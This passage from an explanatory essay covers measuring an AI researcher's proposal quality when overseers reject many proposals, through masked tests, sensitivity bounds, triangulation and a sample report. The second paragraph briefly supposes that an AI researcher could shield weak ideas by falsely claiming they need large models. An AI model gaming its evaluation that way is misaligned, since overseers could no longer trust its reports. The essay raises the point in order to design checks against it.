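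This can distort comparisons between AI researchers. Imagine two with the running example's record, including 24 good ideas among 80 rejected ones. The first proposes quick, small improvements, and 90% of its good ideas pass their pilots. The second proposes ideas that need large models, and 50% of its good ideas pass. For both, 20% of the bad ideas pass. If the lab corrects both scores using the average pass rate for good ideas, 70%, the first scores 53% and the second 43%, although the true rate is 48% for each. If the lab also rewards AI researchers for these scores, it will get more small improvements and fewer ideas that need large models.

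The lab can reduce the problem by calibrating pilots separately for each kind of research, and by asking the AI researcher to state, before any test, the smallest scale at which the idea should work. If a pilot below that scale fails, the proposal stays unlabeled. An AI researcher could protect weak ideas by claiming that they all need large models, so the lab should reserve part of the exploratory budget to run a few of those proposals, chosen at random, at the scale the researcher stated.

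## Checking the estimate and reporting the record

Different remedies can give the same AI researcher very different scores, such as the 56% from the statistical model and the 40% from the panel of overseers in the running example. A lab that doesn't know the true rate can still test its method on known outcomes hidden from the method, work out how wrong the method's main assumption would have to be to change a decision, and compare methods that tend to err in opposite directions.

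### Testing the method on hidden outcomes

In a masked test, the lab hides the results of some approved proposals, applies its method as if overseers had rejected them, and compares the estimates with what happened. If it hides 30 at random, the statistical model will predict about 18 successes and about 18 will have occurred, but this shows only that the hidden proposals resemble the other approved ones.

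The lab should instead hide proposals that overseers nearly rejected, because these are the best available stand-ins for the rejected ones. The lab can identify them from the overseers' recorded forecasts. Narrowly approved proposals tend to turn out worse, at least in medical research. Li and Agha found that, among more than 130,000 grants the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008, a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications.

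Suppose the lab sets aside the results of the 30 approved proposals with the lowest overseer forecasts, half of which cited earlier evidence, and fits the model to the other 90. The model predicts that 71% of the set-aside proposals that cited evidence worked, and 47% of those that cited none. That is about 18 successes in total, but only 12 of the 30 worked. The predicted success rate is 19 points too high, close to the model's 20-point error on the rejected proposals, which the lab can't measure. With only 30 results set aside, chance alone could produce a gap of about 22 points, so the lab should treat the result as a warning and repeat the test as its record grows.

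The test also works for experts and language models, as long as the hidden results are new to them. Staff may remember how a project ended, and the lab's reports may be in a language model's training data.

A method that fails on near-rejections is unlikely to do better on proposals that overseers rejected outright. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because every hidden result comes from a proposal that an overseer approved.

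No test on the recorded data can close this gap. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved this in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. They take any model in which the missing outcomes themselves affect which results are missing, and keep everything it implies about the recorded data, but assume instead that the outcomes are missing at random. The new model fits the records exactly as well as the original but predicts different missing outcomes. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) finds a similar limit for tests of another assumption about missing data. In the running example, a masked test gives the same result whether 24, 48 or 64 of the rejected proposals would have worked.

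### How wrong the assumption would have to be

A sensitivity analysis estimates how strong any unmeasured factors would have to be to overturn a conclusion. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) describes a version that any reader can carry out with just a study's estimate and confidence interval. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy) offers a more specific method for selective labels.

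Let $\mu_1(x)$ be the success rate of approved proposals with recorded features $x$. The analyst assumes that rejected proposals with the same features would succeed at between $\underline{\Gamma}$ and $\overline{\Gamma}$ times that rate:

$$\underline{\Gamma}\,\mu_1(x) \;\leq\; \Pr(Y^*=1 \mid D=0, X=x) \;\leq\; \overline{\Gamma}\,\mu_1(x).$$

Setting both limits to 1 gives the statistical model's assumption that rejected proposals would do exactly as well as similar approved ones. Limits wide enough to allow any success rate give the worst-case bounds again.

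The model predicts that 50% of the rejected proposals would have worked. If the true ratio is $\Gamma$ for every kind of proposal, the AI researcher's score is $0.36 + 0.4 \times 0.5\,\Gamma$, or $0.36 + 0.2\,\Gamma$.

| Ratio $\Gamma$ | Rejected proposals that would have worked | AI researcher's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 56% |
| 0.7 | 35% | 50% |
| 0.6 (true value) | 30% | 48% |
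| 0 | 0% | 36% |

Suppose the lab will give the AI researcher its own budget only if at least half of its proposals would work. The model's estimate of 56% meets that requirement, but the estimate would fall below half if $\Gamma$ were below 0.7. Since the true ratio is 0.6, the lab would grant the budget by mistake. If the lab required only a third, no value of $\Gamma$ would change the decision, because the 72 known successes alone meet that requirement.

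Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy calculated a breakdown value of this kind for 372,346 loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia, about a third of which led to a loan. Among those loans, a credit-scoring model had a Brier score of 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for the rest, so it was less accurate for poorer applicants. The same conclusion holds for all applicants unless those without loans were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers.

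A breakdown value is hard to interpret without an idea of how strong hidden factors usually are. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) calculated that a hidden factor explaining just 0.6% of the remaining variation in both a software feature's use and the outcome could make one estimated effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate may still hold, because real hidden factors might be even weaker. *Causal Identification under Interference* (2026) therefore recommends reporting a breakdown value next to a benchmark on the same scale.

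A recorded factor can serve as the benchmark, and *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) sets out this approach for selected samples. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025) reports that analysts at the travel company Booking.com used a recorded factor of intermediate strength, and that the analysis also helped them explain results to business colleagues.

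In the running example, taking cited evidence into account lowers the predicted success rate of rejected proposals from 60% to 50%, a ratio of 0.83. Unrecorded reasons would need almost twice that effect to reverse the verdict. They actually had more than twice the effect, so the lab would be wrong to find this comparison reassuring. When a log has only one useful feature, that feature's effect is a poor guide to how much the unrecorded reasons matter.

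The masked test gives a better benchmark. The model predicted 17.6 successes among the near-rejections and there were 12, a ratio of 0.68, which is already below 0.7. Testing a random sample of rejected proposals measures the ratio directly. If five of 16 work, the ratio is about 0.6, though 16 results leave a wide margin of error.

### Methods that err in opposite directions

Epidemiologists compare methods with unrelated biases, a practice they call triangulation. In *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017) ask researchers to use methods that address the same question, and to state each method's main sources of bias and, where they can, the expected direction of each bias. Ideally, some of the biases run in opposite directions. If two methods with opposite biases agree, neither bias is likely to be large.

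The statistical model and the overseer panel are one such pair, if the lab expects the model to score too high and the panel too low. If both expectations are right, the true rate lies between 40% and 56%, a much narrower range than the worst-case 36% to 76%.

But these expectations can be wrong. If the overseers share a blind spot and 64 of the rejected proposals would have worked, the true rate is 68% and both methods' estimates are too low. The lab therefore needs some evidence about the direction of each bias, such as results from a random sample, before it relies on the narrower range.

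Comparing outcome regression, reweighting and doubly robust estimation doesn't count as triangulation. All three gave 56% in the running example, but Lawlor and colleagues exclude such comparisons because methods that use the same data share its gaps.

Methods can also disagree because they measured different things. Lawlor and colleagues discuss three kinds of evidence on how lower blood pressure affects heart disease. Genetic studies found the largest benefit, even though the expected biases should have exaggerated the benefit in the other two kinds. This is probably because genetic differences act over a whole lifetime, while the drug trials lasted less than five years on average. A lab that compares small-scale pilots with full-scale runs may find a similar gap, even if both sets of results are accurate.

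Researchers should choose the methods before seeing any results, as *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* advises. A lab that tries five methods before choosing which to report can easily find two that support the score it wants.

### When a good score changes the approvals

People act on scores, which changes the next year's data. Suppose a good record leads overseers to approve 160 of the AI researcher's next 200 proposals instead of 120. The 120 they would have approved anyway produce 72 successes, and the extra 40 succeed 30% of the time, which adds 12. The success rate among approved proposals falls from 60% to 52.5% (84 of 160), even though the AI researcher's proposals are as good as before.

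Meanwhile, the score that counts rejections as failures rises from 36% to 42%. The true rate is 48% in both years. A manager who sees only the first score may decide that the AI researcher has got worse and tell overseers to be stricter. That score will then go back up, and the manager will think the stricter review worked.

How far the visible rate falls depends on how well overseers rank proposals near their cutoff. In 2009, stimulus money let the NIH fund projects that its regular budget would not have covered. Park, Lee and Kim (2015), in *Project selection in NIH*, found that the regularly funded projects were better on average, judging by the number and impact of their publications. But Gowder describes a study of NIH awards to small businesses in which 19 extra awards did about as well on most measures as the 479 that the agency had funded first.

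Approval habits also change as people gain experience with AI systems. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users of the coding agent were more likely to let it proceed without checking each action, but interrupted it more often. These users were approving steps in a task rather than research directions, but the habits of a lab's overseers could change similarly.

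A lab should report its approval rate next to the success rate. It can also use the overseers' forecasts to pick out the proposals that would have passed last year's standard, and score those separately. A lab that runs a random sample of the rejected proposals doesn't need the separate score.

### Models that learn from their own approvals

A stronger feedback loop arises if a model decides what to approve and then learns from the results. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) analyses such loops. Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change what they predict, as when loan applicants adjust their applications to suit a lender's model. Earlier work proved that a model retrained repeatedly on the newest data settles on a stable version if the training meets certain conditions and people don't react too strongly to the model.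 That proof assumed that the lender sees every outcome.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail when the model learns only from cases it accepted, even if applicants don't react at all. In their example, 90% of applicants belong to one group and 10% to another, and everyone would repay. The model has a single adjustable number, which can only favour the smaller group. Any positive value makes the model accept that group alone. Its training data then contain only repayments, and retraining raises the number to its maximum. The model then gives the other 90% the lowest repayment probability it can. If every outcome were visible, training would set the number to zero and the model would treat the groups alike.

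Their remedy is to include the rejected cases in training and assume roughly the worst outcomes for the model's predictions within a plausible range. They prove that the retrained model then stays within a limited distance of the stable model that complete data would have produced, though it may never settle. For a common type of model, the limit on the error from one round of retraining is proportional to

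$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(1-D)\,(u(X)-l(X))\bigr],$$

where $l(X)$ and $u(X)$ are the lowest and highest success rates considered possible for a case with features $X$. In the running example, this quantity equals the width of the range for the AI researcher's score. It is 0.4 with no assumptions, and 0.1 if $\Gamma$ lies between 0.5 and 1.

In a simulation of lending over 400 rounds, the remedy performed almost as well as a model that saw every outcome. Doubly robust estimation performed very poorly, possibly because it needs every applicant to have some chance of approval. The remedy depended on knowing how quickly the chance of repayment can change between similar applicants. Lenders who use a fixed cutoff can't learn this from accepted applicants alone, so Valdrighi and colleagues suggest using expert knowledge or accepting a few applicants at random. Their theorems are about retrained models,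 but overseers who read a yearly score may react less predictably.

### A sample report

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have technical documentation and an appropriate level of accuracy. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that the required documents may omit the missing outcomes that matter most. A report on an AI researcher can avoid this omission by giving the overruled proposals their own entries.

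The sample below uses the version of the running example in which 20 of the 80 overruled proposals were too dangerous to run.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposals | 200, of which overseers approved 120 (60%, the same as last year) |
| Success rate among approved proposals | 60% (72 of 120) |
| Overruled proposals never eligible to run | 25% (20 of 80), all confirmed as unsafe by a second person before the draw |
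| Method | Randomized approval of the other 60, each with probability 0.2, run at full scale |
| Estimated success rate among eligible overruled proposals | 33% (4 of 12), 95% range 13% to 62% |
| Estimated success rate among all 180 eligible proposals | 51%, 95% range 44% to 61% |
| Range for all 200 proposals | 40% to 65%, allowing for sampling error and any outcome for the unsafe ones |
| Likely direction of remaining bias | Too low. Staff guessed that 9 of the 12 were rejected proposals, and may have put less effort into them. |

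If the lab had used the statistical model instead, it would report an estimate of 50% for the overruled proposals, the result of the masked test, and the ratio of 0.7 at which its verdict reverses. It would also report that the estimate is probably too high.

The sample report shows that at least 76 of the AI researcher's 200 proposals (38%) would meet their criteria, because that many already have. It doesn't show that most would, since the range for eligible proposals extends down to 44%.

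The overseers turned down at least four safe proposals that worked, and probably about 20. Their approved proposals did better than the sampled rejections, but the range for the rejections extends to 62%, so the lab can't yet rule out that the overseers chose no better than chance. Running 30 of the 60 instead of 12 would reduce the margin of error to about 12 points either way. The lab didn't compare the gains from the rejected proposals with those from the projects that ran instead, so the report doesn't show whether the rejected proposals would have been better.

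The lab also can't use success rates among approved proposals to show that overseers are stricter with one AI researcher than with another. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) gives an example of a lender that approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. In one group 71% of borrowers repay, and in the other 64%. The lender applies the same standard to both, but more of the first group's applicants are well above it. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) used data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that this effect can produce misleading results in practice. To compare how strict overseers are with two AI researchers, the lab would need to look at the proposals from each that overseers only just approved.
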